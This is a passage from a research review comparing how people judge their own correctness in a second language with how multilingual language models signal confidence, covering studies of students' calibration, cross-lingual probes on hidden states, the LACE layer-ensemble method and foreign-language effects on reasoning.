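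The order of the languages also affected the predictions. In the first experiment, students gave higher average ratings in whichever language came second. Those who began with Spanish averaged 60.2 in Spanish and 65.5 in English, while those who began with English averaged 57.8 in English and 66.8 in Spanish. People seem to judge the second language against the first, so a gap in confidence between languages can depend partly on the order of testing.

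### Whether confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones

Most of these studies measure discrimination with gamma. To calculate it, researchers pair each of a person's right answers with each of their wrong ones and leave out the pairs in which the person was equally confident in both. Gamma is the share of the remaining pairs in which the person was more confident in the right answer, minus the share in which they were more confident in the wrong one. A gamma of 0.44 means the person was more confident in the right answer in 72% of those pairs.

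Temelman-Yogev and colleagues found that students were less accurate in English than in Hebrew but could tell their right answers from their wrong ones about as well in both languages. The average gamma, which measures this ability, was 0.45 in Hebrew and 0.44 in English. The same students also did 15 nonverbal puzzles in which they chose the missing piece of a pattern. These were harder than the reading questions in either language, with 55.5% answered correctly, and the students could not tell which of their answers were right (gamma was 0.01).

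The average difference in gamma was near zero, but the spread of the published scores implies a 95% margin of error of about 0.11, so the true loss could be as large as 0.12. That equals about 6 points of AUROC at most, because AUROC changes by no more than half as much as gamma. The eight smaller models in *Beyond the Final Layer* lost about 10 points on average, and Du and colleagues' larger models lost 2.2. The students therefore kept their discrimination better than the smaller models did, at least on texts that the researchers had chosen to suit the students. The study could not have detected a loss as small as the one in the larger models.

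The word-list experiments by Reyes and colleagues are less informative on this point. They found no difference in gamma between Spanish and English, but gamma was low in both languages, between 0 and 0.3 in the first two experiments and slightly below zero in the third. If people can barely predict which words they will remember in their L1, they can't do much worse in their L2. The researchers could calculate gamma for only about half of the students in the first two experiments, because the others' ratings or answers varied too little.

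In the reading study, discrimination was no worse in English for any group. The students with weaker English had a gamma of 0.32 in English and zero in Spanish, though this difference just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. Reyes and colleagues made half the texts harder to follow by using longer sentences, rarer words and ambiguous pronouns. In the second experiment, the two groups together noticed this difficulty in English but not in Spanish. They rated the harder English texts lower than the easier ones (50 compared with 61) and recalled less from them (45% compared with 56%). They also recalled less from the harder Spanish texts (61% compared with 67%), but rated them higher (66 compared with 61). The researchers suspect that mixing the two languages in one session, which they did only in this experiment, changed what the students paid attention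 to.

#### Children at school in another language

Buehler and colleagues compared ten-year-olds who spoke German natively with classmates of the same age and gender who did not. Because the groups contained different children, the comparison mixes the effect of being tested in an L2 with everything else that differs between the groups. As a useful check, every child matched Japanese characters to pictures, a task in which German hardly mattered. In the second study, with 36 children in each group, they also read short German texts and answered questions about them.

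| Task | Right answers, native speakers | Right answers, non-native speakers | Gamma, native speakers | Gamma, non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters and pictures, first study | 60.2% | 58.3% | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Characters and pictures, second study | 54.0% | 53.3% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| German texts, second study | 54.4% | 38.4% | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The non-native children got far fewer of the reading questions right, but their gamma on them was, if anything, higher than the native speakers'. None of the differences in gamma was statistically significant. Because the groups were small and the scores varied widely, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 or more, so it rules out a collapse in discrimination but not a moderate loss.

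The children could write a question mark if they couldn't think of an answer. Native speakers did so on 12.3% of the reading questions and non-native speakers on 14.6%, a small difference given that the non-native speakers were wrong much more often when they did answer. The instructions encouraged the children to attempt every question, so the non-native speakers may have been following instructions as much as overestimating what they knew.

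### What a person carries from one language to another

If people have a general ability to judge their own knowledge, those who do it well in their L1 should also do it well in their L2. Temelman-Yogev and colleagues found that students who were more confident in Hebrew were also more confident in English (a correlation of 0.55) and on the nonverbal puzzles. Overconfidence in the two languages was more weakly correlated (0.24). Discrimination was almost uncorrelated (0.03), so the students who were best at spotting their mistakes in Hebrew were no better than others at spotting them in English.

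Silawi, Shalhoub-Awwad and Prior (2020) extended the comparison to three languages in *Monitoring of Reading Comprehension Across the First, Second, and Third Language*. They analysed results from 73 students who spoke Arabic as their first language, studied at a university that teaches in Hebrew, and read some course material in English, their third language. For each text, they measured the gap between a student's average confidence and accuracy, ignoring whether the student was over- or underconfident. Students with small gaps in Arabic tended to have small gaps in Hebrew (a correlation of 0.48), and the same was true of Hebrew and English (0.35). The correlation between Arabic and English was only 0.14 and not statistically significant.

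Silawi and colleagues read this as partial support for a general monitoring skill that is harder to use in a language people know less well. Temelman-Yogev and colleagues found a similar pattern between Hebrew and English. Overconfidence in one language predicted overconfidence in the other among students with good English, but hardly at all among those with weak English. This difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051).

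There is a simpler explanation for both findings. Overconfidence depends on accuracy as well as confidence, and weak readers' accuracy in English depends heavily on how much English they know. Their overconfidence in English will then correlate less with their overconfidence in Hebrew or Arabic, even if they form their confidence the same way in every language.

The average gap between confidence and accuracy did not differ significantly among the students' three languages, but this is limited evidence that they were equally well calibrated in each. With five questions per text, scores moved in steps of 20 points. A student who was always 60% confident and had a 60% chance of getting each question right would still have an average gap of about 17 points per text by chance, and noise that large makes real differences between languages hard to detect. The researchers had also chosen the longest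 and most complex texts in Arabic and the simplest in English, and the students understood the Arabic texts less well than the Hebrew ones.

Students' discrimination scores did not correlate between any of the three languages either, but Silawi and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions from that. They calculated gamma from 15 questions per student in each language, which is too few for a stable score, and two unstable scores will seem unrelated even if the underlying abilities are closely linked. The Hebrew and English study also had 15 questions per language, so the same doubt applies to its correlation of 0.03. The averages over all students are more trustworthy than the comparisons between individuals, because averaging cancels much of the noise.

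### Hearing and producing foreign vowels

People can judge their own performance accurately on one skill in a new language and poorly on another. In *Metacognition in Second Language Speech Perception and Production*, Kartushina, Soto and Martin (2023) asked Spanish speakers who were just beginning to learn French to distinguish and pronounce two similar French vowels that Spanish lacks, roughly those in *peu* ("little") and *peur* ("fear"). The learners rated their confidence after each attempt.

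When the learners were listening, their confidence predicted whether they had identified the vowel correctly. When they were speaking, it did not predict how close their vowel came to those of native French speakers, or whether it fell within the native range. Their confidence was about as high in speaking as in listening. Learners who were confident in one task were usually confident in the other, although their performance in the two was unrelated. Some of their confidence therefore seems to have come from a general impression of how they were doing, which was wrong for speaking.

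The experiment shows why a result from reading may not apply to speaking. A reader unsure of an answer can go back to the text, but a learner judging their own vowel has to compare it with a French sound they have only just begun to recognise. The experiment had no Spanish condition, so it doesn't show that people judge their pronunciation worse in an L2 than in their L1.

### What proficiency changes

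Students with better English were both more confident and more accurate in it. Among the Hebrew speakers, English proficiency strongly predicted confidence in English but was not clearly linked to overconfidence or gamma. Among the Spanish speakers, students with better English predicted that they would recall as much in English as in Spanish, and they did. Only the students with weaker English were much less accurate and much more overconfident in English.

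Those students also had trouble with control, or acting on their judgement. On a seven-point scale, they rated the mental demand of the English texts at 5.6 and the Spanish texts at 3.4, and they reported adjusting their effort. They still learned much less from the English texts. Reyes and colleagues conclude that the students could detect the difficulty but not make up for it. The students had little opportunity to make up for it, because each text stayed on the screen for three minutes however hard it was. A student at home could have reread the passage or looked up a word.

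Of the studies here, only Buehler and colleagues' found evidence that discrimination itself improves with proficiency. The 36 non-native children tended to have a higher gamma on the reading questions if their teachers rated their German more highly (a correlation of 0.41). There was no such link among the native speakers. Children may need a certain level of German before they can tell which of their answers about a German text are right. But children with better German also got more questions right, and the study can't separate the effect of proficiency from the effect of getting more questions right.

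When people know a second language well enough to study in it, their confidence falls by about as much as their accuracy, and their discrimination falls by a few points of AUROC at most. Much less is known about people with a weaker L2, partly because nearly all the adults tested were university students (mostly young women in the two Israeli studies), and many were already reading English for their courses.

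The researchers also excluded some of the weakest readers. Buehler and colleagues left out 13 children who got none of the reading questions right, since gamma needs at least one right answer. Silawi and colleagues left out seven students who scored below 30% in any of their languages. Studies of models generally keep such cases. For example, LLaMA3's near-chance score in Yoruba counts towards its average outside English, although a student with the same score would have been left out of the analysis.

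## Whether models carry one signal of correctness across languages

With an open-weight model, researchers can examine the internal states that produced an answer as well as the confidence the model reports. If those states indicate likely mistakes in much the same way in every language, unreliable confidence in Yoruba or Tamil might come from how the model turns that signal into an output rather than from a missing signal.

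### From separate languages to shared layers

A language model is a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. It turns each token into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Each layer adjusts that state based on the token and the ones before it, and the output head turns the final state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In the layers near the input, hidden states depend heavily on the language of the text. In the middle layers, the same sentence in two languages produces more similar states. The states diverge again near the output, where the model has to produce text in one language.

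Researchers disagree about whether a model's middle layers use a form shaped by its dominant language, usually English, or one that is neutral between languages. *Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026) reviews both accounts. On the first, the model converts its input into the dominant language's form, works in that form and converts the result back. In support of this, Schut and colleagues found that words that carry meaning pass through an English-centred space. In support of the second, Shani and Basirat found no consistently dominant language in the middle layers, and several groups found language-specific neurons mainly in the lower and upper layers. Either account would allow one signal of correctness to serve many languages, so finding such a signal would not show which account is right.

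### Recognising a false premise in eight languages

Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, looked for a signal that a question has no answer. They used pairs of similar questions, one with a false premise ("When did Google release ChatGPT?") and one without ("When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?"). Annotators created the pairs by writing a counterpart to each question in an existing English set. GPT-4o translated the questions into Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Malay, Khmer and Lao, and linguists checked the translations.

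For each layer and each language, the researchers trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of the question. They then tested it, without further training, on the other seven languages. Transfer peaked in the middle layers of Llama models and slightly later in Qwen models, then fell in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes transferred worst at layer 3 and best at layer 19. Even at layer 19, a probe trained in English classified 89% of English questions correctly but only 79% of Khmer ones.

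Probes trained on Khmer lost relatively little accuracy when tested on other languages, while probes trained on each of the other languages did worst on Khmer. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the features a probe uses in a low-resource language are also present in the model's high-resource languages, but not the reverse.

These probes detect a property of the question, not of the model's answer. A model could encode that Google did not release ChatGPT and still give the wrong date when asked when OpenAI released it.

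### Moving one language's states onto another's

Xiao and colleagues then asked whether the loss in transfer came from a simple geometric difference between languages. Their simplest correction, mean shifting, moves all the Khmer states by the same amount, so that their average matches the English average:

shifted state = h + (μ_English − μ_Khmer)

Here h is the hidden state for a Khmer question, and each μ is the average hidden state over the training questions in one language. The English probe then takes the shifted state as input.

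Linear projection can also rotate and stretch the states. It uses pairs of training questions that mean the same thing, and finds the matrix W that brings each Khmer state kᵢ as close as possible to its English partner eᵢ:

W = the matrix that minimises Σᵢ ‖eᵢ − kᵢW‖²

projected state = hW

Neither method requires labels showing which questions have false premises. Mean shifting recovered much of the lost accuracy, and linear projection came close to the accuracy of probes trained in the target language. In Qwen2.5-14B, the best result for Khmer was 88.2%, from a probe trained on Malay, and the best for Lao was 86.6%, from a probe trained on Thai. The best results for Thai and Malay were 88.3% and 88.6%. Each figure is somewhat inflated because it is the best of many combinations of layer and probe, but the model's states in Khmer and Lao evidently hold nearly as much information about false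 premises as its states in Thai.

Probes trained on Khmer also did better on other languages, after projection, than on Khmer itself. Xiao and colleagues suggest that projection removes irrelevant detail. Projecting the English states onto Khmer reduced the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of their variation from 116 to 87. A simpler explanation is that the model understands the other languages better. A probe can learn the right pattern from noisy Khmer examples, but it can't recover information that the model failed to extract from a Khmer question.

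Training on translation alone also brought the languages closer together. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to translate questions from Khmer into English, without labeling which ones were answerable. Average probe accuracy in the best layer rose 2.3 points to 88%. Llama-3.1-8B gained more than 10 points in its upper layers after similar training on Khmer and Thai or on Lao and English.

### A probe trained on French answers

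Kyriakou and colleagues tested for a signal of correctness itself. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B answer short factual questions in their own words, in French, English, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese, and used GPT-4.1 to mark the answers. Their probe takes a weighted average of the hidden states from all the layers and turns it into a confidence between 0 and 1:

h̄ = Σₗ αₗhₗ

confidence = σ(v · h̄ + b)

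The weights αₗ add up to 1 and set how much each layer contributes. The vector v is the direction in which states move as answers become more likely to be right, b sets the overall level of confidence, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The probe learns α, v and b from marked answers in one language.

The table shows results for Qwen3 8B on MKQA, a set of questions that people originally typed into a search engine. The probe reads the last token of the answer. The last column uses the average probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer, without a probe.

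| Language | Accuracy | AUROC, probe trained in the same language | AUROC, probe trained in French | AUROC, probe trained in English | AUROC, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 18% | 82% | 82% | 77% | 80% |
| Spanish | 18% | 83% | 82% | 79% | 81% |
| English | 26% | 78% | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| Polish | 16% | 82% | 73% | 74% | 82% |
| Russian | 13% | 79% | 80% | 70% | 79% |
| Japanese | 12% | 87% | 64% | 78% | 81% |

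The French probe worked as well or nearly as well in Spanish and Russian as probes trained in those languages, but it did much worse in Japanese. Across all language pairs, both models and both sets of questions, Kyriakou and colleagues found that discrimination generally fell with linguistic distance. Individual cases varied considerably, though. The English probe reached 78% in Japanese, and in Llama 3.1 the French probe reached 77%.

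When the probe was trained and tested in the same language, its AUROC was no lower outside English. Token probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well in all six languages. On these questions, then, there was no loss of discrimination outside English for a shared signal to explain. However, none of the six is a low-resource language, and the marking was least reliable in Japanese, where GPT-4.1 tended to reject answers that native speakers accepted.

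Kyriakou and colleagues also removed a few neighbouring layers at a time from the probe's input. Removing middle layers hurt the probe most, while removing later ones sometimes improved transfer, probably because those layers carry details specific to French. A probe that weighted every layer equally did about as well as one that learned its weights, so the signal is spread across layers.

#### How confidence can keep its order and lose its scale

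Kyriakou and colleagues found that the French probe's calibration held up best in languages where the model was about as accurate as in French, and did not follow linguistic distance. The link to accuracy makes sense because b reflects how often the model was right in French. If the model is right half as often in Japanese, a probe with the same b will be too confident.

Differences in accuracy can't fully explain the differences in calibration error (ECE). Llama 3.1 answered 27% of the MKQA questions correctly in French and 24% in Spanish, yet the French probe's ECE rose from 11% in French to 54% in Spanish. In Russian, where the model answered only 17% correctly, the probe's ECE was still 11%. Its AUROC was almost the same in Spanish (77%) and Russian (78%).

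The mean shift that Xiao and colleagues found could produce this pattern. Suppose that changing from French to Spanish adds the same vector δ to every hidden state. The probe's score before the squeeze is then

v · (h̄ + δ) + b = (v · h̄ + b) + v · δ

Every score moves by the same amount, v · δ, so the answers stay in the same order and AUROC doesn't change. The model's confidence in them can still move far up or down, depending on how δ lines up with v. Kyriakou and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is right, a mean shift, or a few hundred marked Spanish answers, would repair most of the damage.

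It may also account for part of the fall from 89% to 79% between English and Khmer. Xiao and colleagues scored their probes by accuracy at a fixed cutoff. That accuracy drops when all the scores shift in the same direction, even if the probe still ranks the questions well. This would explain why mean shifting helped so much.

### Probes that do not transfer

Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) found that probes lost much more performance when the language changed. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, they tested four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. On questions about capitals, the models' average accuracy fell from 77% in English to about 25% in Urdu. The table gives the average AUROC of probes that predicted whether an answer was right. Probes trained and tested in English reached 80%.

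| Training data for the probe | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same language | 74% | 70% | 71% | 70% |
| English only | 63% | 54% | 56% | 52% |
| All five languages | 72% | 68% | 71% | 67% |

In Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, a probe trained on English did little better than guessing, although one trained on the language itself worked fairly well. One reason may be that Datta and colleagues read only the last layer, where Xiao and colleagues found that languages diverge again. Hindi, Bengali and Urdu are also less similar to English than most of the languages in *Shared Doubt*.

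A single probe trained on all five languages did nearly as well as five separate ones. This doesn't show that the languages share a signal, because the probe was a small neural network with 256 hidden units, enough to learn a somewhat different rule for each language.

Datta and colleagues stress that the probes' AUROC fell much less than the models' accuracy, which dropped by two thirds in Urdu. This comparison favors the probes, because AUROC can fall only 30 points from 80% before it reaches chance. On exam questions in Bengali, probes trained in Bengali had an AUROC of about 64%, compared with about 80% in English. That drop is roughly half of the distance to chance, so on those questions the signal itself was weaker, or at least harder to find in the last layer.

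How well a probe transfers also depends on the model. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) moved probes between English and Arabic in six models, using 772 matched questions about common misconceptions. Transfer lowered performance in every model, but it worked better in broadly multilingual models, such as Aya, than in two built or tuned for Arabic. Alansari and colleagues rescaled the inputs separately for each language, so a simple difference in scale can't explain the remaining loss.

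### Better confidence before the last layer

A probe has to be trained on marked answers to read a hidden state. *Beyond the Final Layer* avoids this training by using the model's own output head, which normally reads only the last layer. The study applied the head to every layer and recorded the probability each layer gave to the model's final answer. If the model chose B, for example, the study recorded the probability of B at layer 20, layer 21 and so on.

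In English, calibration improved all the way to the last layer. In most other languages it was best a little earlier, from about layer 24 of 32 in LLaMA3 and layer 26 of 32 in Aya, and then got worse. All eight models and a 70-billion-parameter Llama showed this pattern. These layers are later than the ones where probes transfer best, as expected, because the output head can decode a state only once it is close to the form the head was trained on, while a probe can learn to decode other forms.

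The researchers suggest that the last layers adapt the model's states to mostly English output, and that this distorts confidence in other languages. Their evidence is indirect because they only compared layers within finished models. They did not train one model on English output and another on a balanced mixture to test whether the English output caused the distortion.

They used the finding to build a correction called LACE, short for Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble. For each language k, it keeps the layers that were better calibrated than the last layer L on a set of marked answers, and averages their probabilities:

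Gₖ = { l : ECEₗ < ECE_L in language k }

pₖ = (1 / |Gₖ|) Σ pₗ, summed over the layers l in Gₖ

LACE can then rescale the result separately for each language, for example with isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from confidence to the observed share of correct answers. The table shows averages over the 15 languages of MMMLU, including English.

| Model and method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
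| LLaMA3, last layer | 22.4% | 64.1% |
| LLaMA3, LACE | 6.0% | 72.9% |
| LLaMA3, LACE and isotonic regression | 3.1% | 69.1% |
| Aya, last layer | 24.4% | 68.3% |
| Aya, LACE | 11.4% | 68.4% |
| Aya, LACE and isotonic regression | 3.5% | 67.1% |
| LLaMA-3.1 70B, last layer | 23.5% | 65.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1 70B, LACE | 6.1% | 79.4% |

The rise in AUROC matters more than the fall in ECE, because rescaling alone can reduce ECE. In the two Llama models, the earlier layers separated right answers from wrong ones better than the last layer did, by 9 and 14 AUROC points. Some information about correctness was therefore present in the earlier layers but did not reach the output probabilities. In Aya, LACE corrected the scale of the confidence scores but did not change how well they separated right answers from wrong ones.

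Isotonic regression without LACE reduced LLaMA3's ECE only to 20.2%. That comparison favours LACE, because LACE had a separate curve for each language while the last layer had a single curve for all of them. Fitting a separate curve for each language on the last layer would make the comparison fairer.

The gains were smaller when the model answered in its own words. LACE reduced LLaMA3's average ECE outside English from 25.7% to 21.1% on MKQA and from 38.4% to 19.3% on school mathematics problems. In English, it worsened ECE by about 3 points on both tests.

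Some of the largest differences in ECE are not very informative. On the mathematics problems in Bengali, one measure of confidence had an ECE of 66.0% at the last layer and 1.6% at layer 23. But the model solved so few of these problems that uniformly low confidence would be enough to produce the lower figure, as with LLaMA3's low ECE in Yoruba.

### Training a model to report what it knows

LACE and the probes measure a model's confidence from outside. Park and colleagues instead trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether they knew the answer to a question, and tested whether training in English improved these yes-or-no answers in other languages.

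Their method makes many copies of a model, adds a little random noise to each copy's weights, and tests every copy with the same kind of paired questions that they used to measure d′ in commercial models. A copy that answers correctly earns two points if it says it knows the answer and one if it says it doesn't. A copy that answers wrongly earns one point if it says it doesn't know the answer and none if it says it does. The method then moves the original weights towards those of the copies that scored best, and repeats the process. The points for right answers stop a model from earning an easy reward by getting everything wrong and denying that it knows anything.

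The researchers used only English trivia questions for this training, then tested the models on MKQA in three other languages.

| Model | Language | Type-2 d′ before | Type-2 d′ after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Chinese | 0.08 | 0.29 | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Korean | 0.27 | 0.42 | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Spanish | 0.49 | 0.63 | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Chinese | 0.50 | 0.56 | 8.0% |
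| Qwen2.5 3B | Korean | 0.26 | 0.38 | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Spanish | 0.44 | 0.72 | 10.5% |

Discrimination improved in all six cases, but less than in English. On English questions from the same source as MKQA, the smaller model's d′ rose by 0.60, from 0.19 to 0.79. Its gains in the other languages were between 0.14 and 0.21. The scores are uncertain because the models got so few questions right. In Korean, for example, the smaller model's hit rate is based on the 2% of questions it answered correctly.

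Better discrimination did not make the replies useful. By the published figures, the smaller model still answered yes to at least 91% of the Chinese questions it got wrong. Park and colleagues cautiously treat the result as a check that the model did not just learn tricks of English wording, not as proof that its self-knowledge is independent of language.

Training made the model's own replies depend on the signal, which a probe can't show. The changes to the weights were also quite concentrated. Keeping only the largest 10% of them in the smaller model raised d′ on English trivia from 0.20 to 0.75, about three quarters of the full gain. Training may mostly have connected existing information to the model's replies, though even a concentrated change could also have created some new information.

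### What a successful probe shows

For some models and tasks, the evidence fits the view that models carry an equally good signal of their mistakes in every language but express it badly outside English. Earlier layers of the Llama models separated right from wrong answers better than the output did. The question format also matters. When LLaMA3 chose a letter on MMMLU, AUROC was 80% in English and 62% in Japanese. When Llama 3.1 8B answered a selection of questions from the same exam in its own words, the probability of its answer gave an AUROC of 80% in English and 78% in Japanese. The two studies used different prompts and questions, but much of the loss in Japanese may come from the multiple-choice format.

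The conclusion fails for Aya, whose earlier layers were no better at detecting mistakes, and for Bengali exam questions, where even probes trained in Bengali did much worse than English ones. It is also largely untested in the languages where models are weakest. Khmer and Lao appear only in the tests of false premises, and none of the probes for correctness covered a language with as little text as Yoruba.

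A successful probe shows only that people with thousands of marked answers could find a pattern inside the model that separates right from wrong. The model may not use that pattern when it answers. Kyriakou and colleagues removed layers from what the probe could read but didn't change the model's own processing, so their experiment doesn't settle whether the model uses the pattern. A stronger test would alter the pattern inside the model and check whether its answers or stated confidence changed. Xiao and colleagues found that models answered better when given a hint that a question might have a false premise, which suggests that the models were not fully using the information they had.

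A probe can also succeed by picking up on something other than correctness, such as wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published probes for true and false statements with classifiers given only the wording. On most of the sets, the wording-only classifiers were close to chance. But in a model with 13 billion parameters, a probe trained on statements that one number is larger than another was right only 7% of the time on statements that one number is smaller than another. The wording-only classifier also got the answers almost exactly backwards.

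English wording can't directly help a probe with Khmer or Japanese, which use different scripts, so a probe that transfers from English to these languages is less likely to be relying only on wording. It could still rely on clues that remain after translation. A question about a famous city is easier than one about a small county in any language, so a probe could predict many right answers from how famous the place is, without detecting whether the model had retrieved the fact.

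Even within one language, models do not carry a single signal of correctness. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that the direction separating true from false statements varies with the layer, the kind of task and the instructions in the prompt. It emerges in earlier layers for facts and in later ones for reasoning. A probe that transfers from French trivia to Spanish trivia may therefore fail on Spanish mathematics.

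### How far people are similar

Temelman-Yogev and colleagues found that students' confidence in Hebrew predicted their confidence in English, but their skill at spotting mistakes did not carry over. The French probe showed almost the reverse pattern. Its ability to separate right from wrong answers often carried over, but its overall confidence could be badly off.

The two results are compatible because the students' scores show whether differences between people persist across languages, while the probe results show whether one way of reading a single model's states works in two languages. The closest match to the student data is a comparison between models. Among the eight models in *Beyond the Final Layer*, those with a higher AUROC in English also tended to score higher in other languages. The correlation between the published averages was 0.87, compared with 0.03 for the students. Much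 of this contrast probably arises because the students took short tests and because the models differ far more in general ability than students at one university do.

Correlations between questionnaire answers and reading scores can't show whether people use the same internal signal in both languages, because a student who is confident in Hebrew and in English may be relying on one signal or may just be a confident person. To match the probe studies, researchers would have to train a classifier on recordings of a person's brain activity while they answered questions in their first language, then test it on recordings made while they answered in their second.

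## Difficulty and fluency as cues to doubt

Many psychologists doubt that people can inspect their own memory as directly as a probe reads a model's internal states. In 1997 Asher Koriat proposed the cue-utilisation account, in which people infer what they know from cues such as how familiar a question seems or how easily an answer comes to mind. Answers that come easily are often right, so ease is a useful but imperfect cue.

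People read more slowly in a second language and take longer to find the right word. Those who take this difficulty as a sign that they don't know something will be less confident in that language, which is appropriate only if they also make more mistakes in it. The Spanish students who expected to remember fewer words from English lists, but then recognised slightly more of them, may have been misled by this difficulty.

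If English makes every answer feel harder by the same amount, discrimination doesn't change. But if some questions feel harder only because they contain rare words, ease becomes a poorer guide to what the reader knows. The Hebrew-speaking students' discrimination held steady in English, which fits the first case.

### Deciding twice about the same dilemma

In *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions*, Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete (2026) tested whether a second language lowers confidence through this cue. They adapted a method from Thompson and colleagues, who asked people to give the first answer that came to mind, rate how right it felt, and then take as long as they liked over a final answer. Thompson and colleagues found that quick first answers felt more right, and that people spent less time reconsidering them and changed them less often.

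Hu and colleagues recruited Americans who grew up speaking only English and later became fluent in Spanish. They randomly assigned each person to read moral dilemmas in one of the two languages. Each dilemma asked whether a harmful act, such as sacrificing one person to save five, was appropriate. Participants immediately answered yes or no and rated their certainty from 1 to 7, as a measure of their "feeling of rightness". They then reread the dilemma without time pressure, answered again and rated their final confidence on the same scale.

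The researchers preregistered both studies. The first had 24 dilemmas and 150 participants, and the second had 20 different dilemmas and 121 participants. The table gives the estimated effect of reading in Spanish, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for first decision | × 1.34 (1.09 to 1.64) | × 1.61 (1.53 to 1.70) |
| Feeling of rightness, in points | −0.37 (−0.69 to −0.06) | −0.15 (−0.44 to 0.15) |
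| Time for second decision | × 2.21 (1.61 to 3.03) | × 1.41 (1.00 to 1.99) |
| Final confidence, in points | −0.39 (−0.70 to −0.08) | −0.13 (−0.43 to 0.16) |
| Odds of changing the decision | × 2.24 (1.28 to 3.91) | × 0.94 (0.52 to 1.72) |

Language did not change what people decided in either study. In Study 1, people reading in Spanish were slower, less certain at both stages and more likely to change their minds. In Study 2, the Spanish readers were again slower, but the drops in certainty were smaller and not statistically significant, and they changed their minds no more often than the English readers.

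The two studies' results for certainty differ less than their significance tests suggest, because the confidence intervals overlap widely. The average drop in feeling of rightness, weighted towards the more precise estimate, is about a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale. Final confidence also depended on how well people knew Spanish. Among those reading in Spanish, it was 0.24 points lower in Study 1 and 0.27 points lower in Study 2 for each extra point of difference between their self-rated English and Spanish. Both results were statistically significant.

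Hu and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weaker result in Study 2. The dilemmas were less emotional, and each scenario came up in two versions, so participants had read it four times by the end and may have found it easy to process. The group tested in Spanish also rated their Spanish higher than the group tested in English did (5.7 compared with 5.2 out of 7). Participants had to pass a short comprehension quiz in their assigned language before starting, which may have removed weaker readers from the Spanish group only. This may also have happened in Study 1, where 91 people finished in English and only 59 in Spanish. If so, both studies understate how much confidence falls for people with weaker Spanish.

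#### How much the feeling explains

In both studies, when people's first answer had felt less right, they spent longer on the second decision and changed their answer more often. Hu and colleagues conclude that difficulty lowers the feeling of rightness, which prompts more careful thought.

Their figures suggest that this route explains little of the extra time. In Study 1, each extra point of feeling of rightness went with about 9% less time on the second decision and about 32% lower odds of changing it. At those rates, a drop of 0.37 points would add about 4% to the time and 15% to the odds. People reading in Spanish averaged 16.6 seconds on the second decision, compared with 9.0 in English, and their odds of changing it were roughly double. A single rating is a noisy measure of a feeling, so the true rates are probably steeper, but they would have to be many times steeper to explain these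 differences.

Rereading is a simpler explanation for much of the delay. Participants had the whole dilemma in front of them again, and Spanish took them longer to read. Some may have changed their minds because they understood something on the second reading that they had missed on the first. In Study 2, participants reading in Spanish took about 40% longer to make the second decision but didn't change their minds more often, so taking longer is not good evidence of more reconsideration.

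Slowness doesn't always lower confidence. In Study 2, participants took 32 seconds to make their first decision in Spanish and 20 in English, yet their feeling of rightness hardly differed. People who know they read Spanish slowly may discount the delay and judge each answer against what is normal for them in that language.

Moral dilemmas have no agreed correct answer, so the two studies could measure a drop in confidence but not calibration or discrimination. The drop might correct an overconfident person's judgment of what they know or make a well-calibrated person too unsure.

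### Whether difficulty leads to better thinking

Early experiments on whether people reason better in a foreign language found that some biases were weaker. For example, people's choices depended less on whether the options were described in terms of lives saved or lives lost. One explanation is that the difficulty of the language makes people stop and think. Another is that a foreign language carries less emotion.

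Problems that have a tempting wrong answer but no emotional content help distinguish between these explanations. In one such problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. If people think harder in a foreign language, they should do better on these problems when working in one.

Mækelæ and Pfuhl (2019), in *Deliberate reasoning is not affected by language*, gave 16 problems of this general kind to 473 Norwegian and Dutch speakers. Some read them in their first language, some in English and some in alternating languages. Average scores were 11.1 in the first language and 11.2 in English. Participants' estimates of how many problems they had solved averaged 97% of the true number in the first language and 90% in English, but the difference was not statistically significant.

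Perceived effort hardly differed either, at 50.8 out of 100 in the first language and 52.2 in English. Since English did not make the problems feel harder, the cue-utilisation account predicts little change in confidence. Participants who were less fluent in English took longer to answer, but most were good at it, so the study provides little evidence about people who struggle with English.

In *"Piensa" Twice*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) had already found that using a foreign language did not affect scores on the cognitive reflection test, a short set of problems like the bat-and-ball problem. *Using a foreign language does not make you think more*, by Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues, found no effect on the same test or on numeracy, and *Testing the Foreign Language Effect on Cognitive Reflection in Older Adults* (2021) found no improvement in older people.

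These results show that people don't get more of the problems right in a foreign language, but they are weaker evidence about how much people think. *Metareasoning*, a review of research on how people monitor their reasoning, describes an experiment in which most people who got such a problem right after reflection had already got it right under extreme time pressure. So someone could think longer in a foreign language and still get the same score.

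#### Noticing a conflict between logic and belief

In experiments published in 2020, Michał Białek and his colleagues found that people reasoned worse when using a foreign language. They asked people whether conclusions followed logically from two premises. In some problems logic and belief conflicted, as in "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers." The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because other things need water too. To answer correctly, a person has to notice that the conclusion is tempting because it is true, even though the premises don't support it.

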